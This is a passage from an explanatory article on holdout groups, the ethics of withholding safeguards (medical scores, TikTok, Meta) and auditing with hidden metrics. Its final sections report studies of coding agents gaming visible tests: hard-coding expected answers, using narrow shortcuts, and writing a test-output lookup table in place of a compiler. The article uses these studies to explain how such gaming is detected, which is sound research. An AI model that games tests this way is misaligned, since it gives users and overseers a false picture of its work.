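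In the earlier example of a health service's warning system, an even split left 3,840 of 7,680 patients without warnings, which would mean about 77 extra complications. Suppose the health service instead spreads the same patients evenly over four quarters and halves the share without warnings each quarter, from 50% to about 6%. Only 1,800 patients would then go without warnings, which would mean about 36 extra complications. But the variance of the comparison would rise by about 45%. There is also an 8% chance that the patients without warnings would look better off after the first quarter, in which case a bandit would begin by wrongly shifting patients into that group.

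The results are harder to analyse than those of a fixed experiment. Suppose a treatment works half the time, and a hospital tries it on a second patient only if it worked on the first. The observed success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. The average is too low because the hospital collects more data after an early success, which can dilute it, but not after an early failure.

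Changes over time cause another error. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a month with one of two equally good options. In the first month it splits the patients evenly, and 10% have complications. In the second month it gives 90% of patients option A, and a winter infection raises the complication rate to 20% for both options. Over the two months, the rate is 16.4% for A and 11.7% for B, even though the options are equally good.

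Inverse-propensity weighting can correct both errors if no probability reaches zero. But a bandit that keeps a minimum share of cases outside the system still has a small holdout. Bandits also need quick results, which payment disputes don't provide. If a company uses a faster measure such as clicks, the bandit will favour whatever raises clicks.

### When a small holdout is the better choice

Noise and bandits need new randomness, while reusing a trial relies on the randomness already in it. Regression discontinuity doesn't need a deliberate experiment, but it works only where chance largely decides which side of the cutoff a case falls on. Virtual control groups, reject inference and comparisons based on ordinary records don't need randomness, but they rest on assumptions that the organisation can't fully check with the same data.

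A small amount of randomisation can replace many assumptions. If LendingClub had approved a random 1% of the applications it rejected in 2012, it would have made about 3,370 extra loans. Those loans would have shown the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 1.7 percentage points, whereas the existing records are consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) report that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough in their experiments to show how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also warn that a lender judging by accuracy alone would have decided against approving these applicants.

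*JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, likewise found that making 8% of decisions at random reduced the system's score by only about 0.5%, though it didn't measure the effect on the cash collected. Random decisions can be much more expensive in other settings, such as lending. Two thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad, and a lender that approved the same share of large mortgages at random could lose a lot of money.

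A temporary holdout makes sense when a substitute looks promising but is untested. A lender could approve some applicants at random for a few months, find out which method of reject inference works on its own customers, and use that method until its model or applicants change noticeably. This costs far less than a permanent holdout, but the lender has to decide in advance what would make it repeat the check.

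A partial holdout is better when only a few cases are uncertain. In the warning example, the old trial already covers 90% of patients, so the health service only needs to randomise warnings for the 10% with a predicted risk between 20% and 30%. If it wants to measure how the whole system affects people over several years, it will need a long-term holdout, because none of these substitutes measures that.

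## When is it acceptable to leave people outside the system?

When a health service keeps a long-term holdout from its warning system, some patients go without warnings so that the system stays accurate for everyone else. If the warnings work, those patients are worse off. In the pre-eclampsia example, about 12,700 pregnancies would go without a score so that doctors had up-to-date scores for the other 387,000. If we take the published risks at face value, we would expect one extra case for roughly every 310 women in the holdout.

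One defence of leaving people out is that, before the draw, it can lower everyone's risk. In the easy case for sizing a holdout, the best holdout for a million people led to 200 extra bad outcomes in all, whereas keeping the old score might lead to, say, 1,000. Before anyone knows who will be held out, using the holdout would then reduce each person's risk of an extra bad outcome from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, so even someone who cared only about their own health would agree to it. After the draw, the 10,000 people in the holdout have a risk of one in 100, ten times what they would have had with the old score.

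A holdout is harder to justify when the benefit goes to other people. Most women in the pre-eclampsia holdout won't be pregnant again when the new score is ready. They may have benefited from an earlier holdout, if there was one, but otherwise they give something up for strangers without being asked.

### Equipoise

In medicine, the usual justification for assigning patients at random is *equipoise*, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. If doctors don't know whether a new drug is better than the old one, then as far as anyone can tell, a patient loses nothing by getting either.

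A holdout from a new system can meet the condition of equipoise, because nobody knows yet whether its warnings will help doctors or distract them. Chislett and colleagues argue that equipoise can hold only when a hospital first introduces a risk score, because an established score has either proved useful, so there is no equipoise, or proved useless, so the hospital should stop using it.

It is hard to say exactly when equipoise ends, because the evidence arrives gradually. Take the earlier experiment with 3,840 patients in each group, in which warnings reduce complications from 12% to 10%. Halfway through, the expected difference is already about two standard errors. A doctor who saw that result would probably want warnings for her own patients, but 1,920 more patients are still due to go without them.

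A hospital that is introducing a system can reduce what people lose by being left out if it runs a *stepped-wedge* trial. The hospital gives the system to all its clinics in a random order, and the clinics still waiting serve as the holdout. No clinic goes without the system permanently, and a health service may be unable to train every clinic at once anyway. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial that used this design for a model of emergency hospital admissions.

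Chislett and colleagues defend holdouts for retraining without relying on equipoise. A clinical trial tries to improve on a standard of care that stays roughly the same if the trial fails, whereas a risk score gets worse if nobody updates it. The purpose of the holdout is therefore maintenance rather than gaining knowledge. This is a real difference, but the people in the holdout lose just as much whether the hospital calls it maintenance or research.

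The choice between a useful score and a useless one leaves out scores that used to be useful. Once treatments and patients have changed, an old score may no longer help, and the hospital can't be sure without a comparison. Some equipoise may then return, and people probably lose less by going without an outdated score than a recently updated one. This is an ethical reason, in addition to the statistical one, to hold people out late in the period between updates.

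### Random patients, whole hospitals or volunteers

Chislett and colleagues, who write mainly about Britain, consider three ways to choose a holdout. A hospital could draw individual patients at random, a health service could draw whole hospitals or areas, or patients could volunteer. They judge each method by the four usual principles of medical ethics, which are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (letting patients choose) and justice (distributing care fairly), and also by informed consent:

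| Principle | Random patients | Random hospitals or areas | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Doctors can't use a helpful score for some patients, but the next score is better for everyone | Doctors can use everything available where they work, but care differs between areas | Patients knowingly give up a benefit, but the next score is likely to be worse for everyone |
| Non-maleficence | Wrong if lacking a score could do serious harm | The same | The same, even with consent |
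| Autonomy | Patients have no say in whether doctors use a score | The same, though everyone in an area is in the same position | Patients choose and can withdraw |
| Justice | No group is over-represented, except by chance | The chosen areas may have unusual patients or worse health | Some groups volunteer more, so they bear more of the risk, and the score may be less accurate for the others |
| Consent | None | None | From everyone in the holdout |

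In all three designs, patients in the holdout can still get any treatment available to other patients. They and their doctors lack only the score, which may matter little if it is one consideration among many. Honesty is also a concern, because a patient who knows that the hospital uses risk scores would reasonably expect to have one and may not know that the doctor doesn't have it.

Using only volunteers for the holdout solves the problem of consent but makes the holdout unrepresentative. Suppose that 10% of patients would have a complication without the score, but only 6% of volunteers would, because healthier people are more willing to take part. A score trained on the volunteers would underestimate the risk for everybody else. The hospital could balance the volunteers by age and sex, but this wouldn't correct for differences it hasn't recorded. Chislett and colleagues also worry that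 doctors might pressure patients who find it hard to refuse, and that people from under-represented groups might feel they had to volunteer so that the next score would work for people like them.

Holding out whole hospitals avoids treating patients in the same ward differently, and Chislett and colleagues think it may offer patients some extra protection. But in the earlier calculation with 100 patients per hospital, it withheld the system from about three times as many patients as individual assignment would.

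As a compromise, the health service could announce the holdout, let people opt out in advance, and draw at random from everyone else. If 3% of patients opted out, and their risk was 20% when the average was 10%, the average risk among the rest would be 9.7%. A score trained on them would be off by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the volunteers. The health service also wouldn't have to tell people which group they are in, which is useful when membership of the holdout has to stay secret. But few people read such announcements, so not opting out is much weaker evidence of agreement than volunteering.

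### Where Chislett and colleagues draw the line

Chislett and colleagues compare two scores that are in use. One is SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. Some of the same researchers updated it without a holdout. Family doctors can look up the score and may arrange closer follow-up, but they don't have to take any particular action. Chislett and colleagues think withholding it would probably do little harm, and none immediately.

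The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. Chislett and colleagues reject a holdout for this system, with or without consent, because a missed alert could do severe harm within hours and the patients are too ill to consent freely. But they assume that the alerts help. If a hospital were installing such a system for the first time and nobody knew whether it worked, that uncertainty (equipoise) could still justify a trial.

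The formula for the best holdout size would give the same answer for these two scores, because making the outcome ten times as serious multiplies both the harm of having no score and the harm of using an inaccurate one by ten. Chislett and colleagues also observe that these two harms tend to rise together. If a sepsis alert is different, it must be because there is a limit to what a hospital may do to one patient for the sake of others, however large the total benefit.

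The strongest objection to any medical holdout is that doctors have a duty to their current patients. If an accurate score exists, the doctor ought to consider it, and a benefit to future patients doesn't justify withholding it from someone who hasn't agreed. Chislett and colleagues reply that a hospital has to choose between never updating its score, updating it without a holdout, and updating it with one. Each option violates at least one ethical principle, so a violation alone can't rule out a method, and the hospital has to weigh the risks.

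The reply shows that a hospital doesn't avoid a violation merely by avoiding a holdout, but it doesn't show that the three violations are equally bad. An outdated score disadvantages everyone who relies on it, while a holdout singles out particular people to be worse off. The list of options is also complete only while the hospital's records are incomplete. Chislett and colleagues accept that causal modelling might replace the holdout if hospitals recorded every intervention, which they say no part of the health system does yet.

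One recommendation is to decide case by case. A hospital can argue for a holdout without consent if the predicted outcome involves no immediate serious harm and the patients are not vulnerable. It should first consult patients and clinicians, because discovering the holdout later could damage their trust in the health service.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop users from getting long runs of videos on the same harmful theme. It withheld the change from about 10% of US users (about 15 million people) in a test that lasted up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts an August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek report on the test, which drew on a confidential review that TikTok wrote in March 2023. One of the users who didn't get the change was a 16-year-old who later died.

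The review gives a reason for the design in a passage quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026), where TikTok described a "delicate balance" between safety and its ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. TikTok may have been quite uncertain about how the safeguard would affect its daily traffic, but equipoise requires uncertainty about which version is better for the people in the experiment.

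The review also calls the test a "backtest", Statsig's word for removing a change from a small group after launch. Stanciuc writes that the group stayed on the old version, while Carville writes that TikTok switched the safeguard off for that group. If the safeguard had already launched, TikTok had presumably decided it was worth having, which makes the case for equipoise even weaker.

A group of 15 million makes sense only for measuring very small changes. Suppose that 60% of users open the app on a given day. By the formula used earlier for the health service, TikTok could detect a change in that figure of about 0.04 percentage points from a single day's data, or 0.11 points with a group of 1.5 million. To test whether the safeguard halved the share of users who saw long runs of harmful videos, say from 2% to 1%, about 1,500 people would have been enough.

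The review recommended reducing the group to less than 1% of users, according to *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (Shopifreaks, 2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg story. Bloomberg Businessweek published the document in early September, according to the Greek news report *Bloomberg* (Cretalive, 2026).

On 19 August two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, sent TikTok a letter with 13 questions (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). They called the decision "depraved" but accepted that companies commonly test whether a safety measure works. They objected that TikTok had seemed fixated on the loss of engagement and had included minors. They also noted that when TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid such runs of videos, it did not disclose that some users would not get the protection.

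Several of the senators' questions would help settle whether the test was defensible: what evidence of harm TikTok had when the test began, whether it had assessed the risks, whether it had considered leaving minors out, and what the test showed about exposure to harmful content. The senators also asked whether any such tests on minors were still running. The deadline for answers was 1 September. The next day, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported that Blumenthal was demanding answers.

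TikTok told Bloomberg that it was deeply committed to users' safety and continued to invest in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. But a feed can be harmful even if each video in it is allowed, so this doesn't address the main question. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in a later court filing, the company confirmed that some users keep the original version during its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The denial would be convincing if the safeguard had no effect on what users saw. The test results could show whether that was the case, which is a good reason to publish them.

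### New York's allegations about a placebo

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok gave users in its control groups an experience that was "less safe by design". She sued the company in 2024 over the safety of young users and filed an amended complaint at the end of August 2026. A judge later ordered the new allegations unsealed.

The complaint describes a second kind of test, which Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*. TikTok's Algo Refresh tool is meant to reset a user's recommendations. According to the complaint, TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, and these users believed they had reset their feeds. The company allegedly ran these tests in 2023 to compare how long people stayed on the site and how much advertising revenue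 they brought in.

A placebo has a legitimate scientific purpose. If TikTok hid the button from some users, it would learn the effect of offering the tool, which includes any reassurance people get from pressing a button. By giving some users a fake button, it can separate that reassurance from the effect of the reset. But patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial normally know they might get the placebo. The TikTok users had asked for help and, if the allegations are true, the company led them to think they had received it. Some may then have stopped looking for other ways to change their feeds, such as blocking accounts or taking a break from the app.

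The complaint quotes a TikTok product manager who objected internally that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". James also alleges that TikTok misled everyone who used the working version, because the reset was only temporary.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work in the real world. In September it settled a similar case about young users' safety by agreeing to pay Alabama up to $300 million and change how the app works for teenagers there. New York's case was still pending in October.

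### Delaying action on posts

Meta's integrity holdouts are narrower. They only delay action on a small subset of rule-breaking posts, for at most 7 or 28 days depending on the version of the policy, and they exclude severe violations. Meta says it needs them as a baseline for judging how well enforcement works and where to invest in it.

Besides the time limit, an important difference is who bears the risk. TikTok randomised people, so someone in its holdout went without the safeguard every time they opened the app. Meta randomises posts, so no user loses the whole protection. For example, if Meta delays action on 1% of the posts it would otherwise remove, a user who would have come across 100 such posts with no removals at all sees about one more post than they would without the holdout.

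But Meta also learns less from this design. It can learn how many people would have seen a post, but not how months in an unprotected feed affect a person, because nobody has such a feed. A week is also long enough for a popular post to reach many people. Meta doesn't give a figure for its "small subset", so outsiders can't work out how much harmful content the holdouts leave online.

### Which rules apply

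Many experiments on people need approval from an ethics board, but a company's own tests often don't. In the United States, the main federal regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that tests its own product with its own money usually falls outside it. The rule defines research as systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a hospital might argue that a holdout for retraining is maintenance, not research.

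Where the Common Rule applies, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. A holdout from a score like SPARRA might meet these conditions, but one from a sepsis alert almost certainly wouldn't. Children normally need a parent's permission to take part.

Britain's Health Research Authority treats random assignment as a sign that a project is research, so a random holdout in the National Health Service would probably need an ethics committee's approval. Chislett and colleagues note that British doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a risk score, and that hospitals don't necessarily need it to train a model on patients' records. But they think withholding a score may ethically require consent, because the hospital does it for other people's benefit.

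Consumer law applies to companies whether or not a test counts as research. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. People can hardly avoid a holdout they don't know about, but a regulator would still have to show that the missing safeguard was likely to injure them. Deception is probably easier to prove, since a button labelled "reset feed" is misleading if it doesn't reset the feed, even if nobody is harmed.

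Online safety laws go further. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of safety. The largest platforms must also assess serious risks before they introduce features likely to affect those risks significantly. The Act lists testing and adapting recommendation algorithms among the ways to reduce risk, so it doesn't forbid experiments. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to assess the risks to them and take proportionate steps to protect them. Random assignment probably wouldn't excuse a platform for failing to protect some of those children. TikTok's test, however, took place in the United States and began before either law's duties took effect.

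The senators' Kids Online Safety Act would create a similar duty in American law by requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors' mental health. A Senate committee unanimously advanced it on 5 August, the day after Bloomberg's story appeared. The House had passed a related bill in June that omitted that duty because of concerns about free speech. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, considered the Senate version unlikely to pass in the current session.

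### Conditions for an acceptable holdout

These cases suggest several conditions, though people disagree about nearly all of them. The most basic is that a holdout from a protective system should be no larger than needed to answer a question about people's welfare. A company could object that it also needs to know how much a safeguard reduces engagement, and that managers would be more willing to keep the safeguard if a test showed almost no reduction. That is a reason to record engagement during the test, but hardly a reason to leave millions more people without the safeguard to measure the effect more precisely.

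The length of a holdout matters as much as its size. Leaving 15 million people without the safeguard for a year adds up to 15 million person-years, while leaving out 1% of users for a month would add up to 125,000, or 120 times fewer. Some effects take longer than a month to appear, so a strict time limit can miss them. A company could start with a short test and extend it only if the first results showed no sign of harm.

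A *stopping rule* states in advance what result would end the holdout early. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so the rule has to allow for them. With five checks, one standard rule requires a difference of about 2.41 standard errors at each check, instead of 1.96, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For signs of harm, an organisation might reasonably accept more false alarms, because stopping too early loses only some information.

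Stopping rules don't work for rare and severe harms. Suppose such a harm affects one person in 100,000 each year, and withholding a safeguard raises the rate by 20%. A holdout of 1.5 million people would have about 18 cases a year instead of 15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A holdout of 15 million would have 180 instead of 150, enough to detect, but only after 30 extra people have been harmed. An organisation therefore has to exclude severe harms from the holdout before it starts, as Meta does and as Chislett and colleagues recommend for sepsis.

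Children are a harder case, and the senators' questions suggest that TikTok should at least have considered leaving them out of the holdout. But if every child gets a new safeguard on the same day, the company may never learn whether it works for children, who could respond differently from adults. It could test the safeguard on adults first, introduce it to children in a random order over a few weeks, or, as Meta does, delay action on a few less harmful posts. Research rules allow studies on children but normally require a parent's permission, which TikTok could not have obtained for a secret test.

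The disagreement about disclosure is mostly about how much people need to know. Chislett and colleagues argue that asking each patient for consent would bias the holdout, and a fraud team would add that thieves would look for the exempt accounts. An organisation could still publish a notice that holdouts exist, with their maximum size and duration and the harms they exclude. Meta publishes some of this information. An organisation could also publish the results afterwards without naming participants. A placebo version of a safety tool needs more than a general notice, because the person has asked for the real tool.

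Someone who gains nothing from the target metric should approve the holdout and be able to end it. Chislett and colleagues want clinicians, patients and researchers from several fields involved. Large platforms run too many experiments for outside review of each one to be practical, and most tests of a button's colour don't need it. A platform could limit review to tests that withhold, weaken or delay a protection, which is roughly the list the senators asked TikTok to produce.

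## How does auditing with a hidden metric work, and how long does it keep working?

The online shop in the earlier example could measure how much its recommendations added to sales, but not whether customers were glad to own what they had bought. To check that, it could phone a random sample of buyers three months after their purchase and ask whether they would buy the same thing again. The survey is a hidden metric if the shop hides the answers from the recommendation team and its software, and pays nobody for improving them.

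### Two measures with different errors

In the earlier notation, the target metric is V + G, where V reflects the goal and G can rise without it. The hidden metric has an error too, so we need one symbol for each:

target metric = V + G<sub>1</sub>

hidden metric = V + G<sub>2</sub>

The difference between the two is G<sub>1</sub> − G<sub>2</sub>, because V cancels out. Pressure on the target metric can raise V, G<sub>1</sub> or both, but there is no particular reason for it to change G<sub>2</sub>. If sales rise by 10 points and the survey score by 6, an increase in G<sub>1</sub> probably accounts for about 4 points of the rise in sales, apart from chance.

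Some gap appears even if everyone is honest. Suppose V and G<sub>1</sub> vary equally among the versions a team has built, and the shop picks one that scores 10 points above average. As before, we expect V to be only 5 points above average, and the hidden metric should also show about 5. If the two errors tend to rise together, with covariance c, the expected hidden score is

10 × (σ<sub>V</sub>² + c) / (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>G</sub>²)

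where σ<sub>G</sub>² is the variance of G<sub>1</sub>. With both variances at 1 and c at 0.5, the hidden metric shows 7.5 points. The goal has still improved by only 5, so the audit finds half of the inflation and misses the rest.

The method therefore depends on four conditions:

- The hidden metric has to track the goal. If it picks up only half of every real improvement, an honest gain of 10 points looks like 5 points of gaming.
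- It should share few loopholes with the target metric. Return rates would be a poor check on the shop if its software had learned to recommend cheap things that aren't worth posting back.
- Nobody under audit should gain by raising it.
- Nobody should use it to train, tune or choose the system. This condition is the easiest to break without noticing.

### School tests in Kentucky and Texas

The clearest field evidence comes from American schools. In the 1990s, several states rewarded or penalised schools based on pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government also ran the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils across the country. NAEP reported no results for individual pupils or schools, and each pupil answered only some of the questions, so teachers had little to gain by preparing a class for it.

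NAEP isn't secret, and *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) calls it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes" because state leaders have to answer for published results. But the teachers and schools under pressure couldn't see their own NAEP scores or earn anything by raising them.

Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, was a demanding case because its designers had tried to prevent score inflation. It relied partly on written and practical work instead of multiple choice, and it partly followed NAEP's framework. *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) compared the two tests. Fourth-graders made large gains in reading on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994, but these gains did not appear on NAEP. Maths scores improved on NAEP by about a quarter as much as on KIRIS, which was typical of other states.

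*Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004), a study of state school systems, covers Kentucky's maths results over a longer period. Between 1992 and 1996, the share of fourth-graders rated proficient rose from 5% to 14% on KIRIS and from 13% to 16% on NAEP. The share of eighth-graders rose from 13% to 28% on KIRIS and from 14% to 16% on NAEP.

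Texas had gains so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the state test, TAAS, with NAEP:

| Subject and period | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Kentucky, eighth-grade maths, 1992–96 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

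The Texas gains are in standard deviations, given as ranges because they differed between ethnic groups. The Kentucky gains use a similar scale for differences between percentages, so the two states' gains are only roughly comparable. Texas made real progress in fourth-grade maths, where its NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 were well above the national trend, but its TAAS gains were larger.

The two tests also gave different results on racial inequality. Over the four years to 1998, the gap between black and white pupils narrowed a great deal on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, leaving the TAAS gap about half the size of the NAEP gap. A state that looked only at its own test would have concluded that its policy was helping black pupils to catch up.

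In a separate exercise, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But schools' average TAAS maths scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with their averages on the other maths test. The sample of schools was small and not representative, but the result is strange for two tests of the same subject taken a few weeks apart.

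### Other explanations for the gap

Scores on two tests could also diverge because the tests cover different content, which is the most serious alternative explanation to score inflation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a critique of the Texas study, argues that pupils should gain more on a test that matches what their state teaches. If Texas schools taught more of the Texas curriculum, TAAS scores would rise faster than NAEP scores without any gaming. CRESST (2003), a research centre on testing, accepts that even real gains carry over only partly from one test to another, and concludes that this kind of comparison is useful only when the disparity is very large.

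In Kentucky the gap was very large. Differences in content could explain a ratio of four to one only if three quarters of what pupils had learned lay outside a national test on which the state had partly modelled its own. Within KIRIS, the state's test, schools with large gains also tended to do unusually well on reused questions compared with new ones, which suggests that teachers had coached pupils on old questions, though Koretz and Barron describe this evidence as more ambiguous than the comparison with other tests. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers said that the first gains in their schools owed much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

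Effort is a weaker explanation. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but if they try equally little every time, the trend is unaffected. The gap would grow only if they tried less on NAEP each year or more on the state test, and extra effort on test day is not extra learning. Kentucky's high-school pupils also took the ACT, a college admissions test on which they had every reason to do well. Their KIRIS gains in maths and reading did not appear there either, and in science the ACT gain was only a fifth as large. (Pupils who apply to college are a selected group, so this comparison has its own weakness.)

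The audit can also mislead if the mix of people taking it changes. Kentucky's NAEP reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But according to Wise, the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the test because of disability or limited English also rose, from 3.9% of the weighted sample to 8.9% in 1998. If the additional 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, leaving them out would account for 2 of the 5.9 points. Wise estimated what the excluded pupils would have scored from their results on the state test, which NAEP was meant to check. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain held up.

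The inflation is better established than its cause. In Maine, where the state test carried lower stakes than in Kentucky, Lee and colleagues found fourth-grade maths gains of 0.39 on the state test and 0.03 on NAEP, a wider gap than Kentucky's. They point out that both states had changed the format of their tests and linked each year's scale only to the year before, so errors could build up. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting article, blames inflated scores on lax test security rather than high stakes. This is compatible with the usual explanation, because a teacher who has seen the questions in advance is more likely to use them if a bonus depends on the result.

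More recent data suggest a smaller problem. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that state test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. The paper doesn't try to separate score inflation from differences in what the tests cover. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, so its two-year changes have a typical error of about 0.045 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gap. The gap is visible in an average over hundreds of comparisons, but an official who accused a single state of gaming based on one two-year result would mostly be reacting to noise.

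The target metric is still useful to an auditor. When Reardon and colleagues combined the results of the two tests, after allowing for the state tests' upward bias, they estimated that the typical error in measuring a state's progress since 2015 fell from 0.046 to 0.022.

### A reward that keeps rising

Nobody knows how much the pupils in the school data really learned. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large model to score answers and treating its scores, the "gold" reward, as what people really wanted. They then trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate it, using a limited set of its judgements, and optimised a language model against these proxies.

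At first both scores rose. With more optimisation the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward levelled off and then fell. One of their methods was simply to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The quantity d measures how far the selection has moved the model's answers from their original distribution, while α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, to take simple numbers, the curve looks like this:

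| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The winning answer's average proxy score rises throughout the table, because the highest score among more answers can't be lower on average. Someone who saw only the proxy would continue to 22,000 answers and lose a quarter of the benefit, while someone who could occasionally check the gold reward would stop at around 150. Proxy models that were larger or trained on more data generally allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell.

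This demonstration is cleaner than Kentucky's, but the auditor's task was easier because the gold reward was right by definition. A real auditor has only another imperfect measure, which may start to fall later than performance on the real goal does, or may not fall at all.

### Hidden tests for coding models

The method is now most practical in programming. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software by itself, usually works until its program passes a set of automated tests. Passing them is the target metric. The agent can pass by solving the problem or by storing the expected answers in a table. An auditor can withhold some tests from the agent and check whether the program passes those too.

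Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial agents 154 difficult programming problems and left the visible tests open to abuse. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. The researchers read these and found that seven contained hard-coded answers or similar cheating, three relied on a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

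The hidden tests also missed some gaming. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests, because both sets came from the same narrow collection. This failed the condition, one of the four, that the two sets not share a loophole.

Language models that read the finished code did better. Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as judges. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, two made no mistakes and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. But the whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and people had mainly checked submissions that some method had already flagged. On the other nine problems, where the tests were faulty or too strict, most judges missed two cases. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to find larger programs harder. They also note that hidden tests are cheaper, and that a program can't get past them by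 including instructions to the judge.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of hidden test, one that combines features the visible tests check separately. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system. For a database, for example, the hidden tests combine several commands in one query. The written specification given to the agent requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes every test, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

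All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how it searched for solutions. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though with a lot of scatter. Stronger models had smaller gaps. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the right output for each test.

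Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, their term for metric gaming by a model. That term seems too strong if it implies cheating, since an honest programmer can also build parts that work separately but fail together. Either way, the visible score differs from the quality of the software, which is what a customer cares about.

Honest work rarely scores worse on hidden tests drawn from the same collection as the visible ones, but these tests have the same loopholes. Hidden tests of a different kind close more loopholes, but some of the gap between visible and hidden scores is then ordinary failure on harder questions. Texas had this problem because NAEP tested different material from TAAS.

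Zhao and colleagues found that the gap persisted as agents spent longer on a task, and that the largest gaps often grew. For OpenAI's Codex, the gap was largest with a method that always kept the version with the best visible score.

### How choosing wears out secrecy

Suppose the shop has a good hidden survey and uses it to choose what to launch. The recommendation team builds k versions, an auditor surveys buyers under each one, and the shop launches the version with the best survey score. The shop is now optimising the hidden metric, even though the team never sees any scores.

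Let V and G<sub>2</sub> each have a standard deviation of 1 point among the candidates, independently of each other and with normal distributions. The winner's expected scores, compared with an average candidate, are:

| Candidates (k) | Hidden score | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

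Choosing this way is worthwhile because the true gain grows with k. But the shop can no longer use the survey as a check. Half of the improvement in the survey is now error, and the shop cannot use the survey to separate that error from the true gain.

As with the target metric, measuring the winner again on new buyers removes chance error but not lasting error. For example, if people tend to say they would buy a fashionable brand again whether or not they use it, the survey will favour versions that recommend fashionable brands, however many people the shop phones.

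Lasting errors also build up from one launch to the next. Suppose the team develops two variants of the current version every month, each differing from it at random by the same amounts as before, and the auditor tells the team only which one to keep. After ten months and ten one-word answers from the auditor, the survey score has risen by about 8 points and the goal by about 4.

The survey stays useful for much longer if the auditor uses it only as an alarm, to veto the worst versions. Vetoing the worst-scoring 5% raises the average hidden score by about 0.15 points, of which 0.08 is error, whereas choosing the best of ten versions adds 1.09 points of error. The advantage disappears if the team can make small changes to a vetoed version and resubmit it until it passes.

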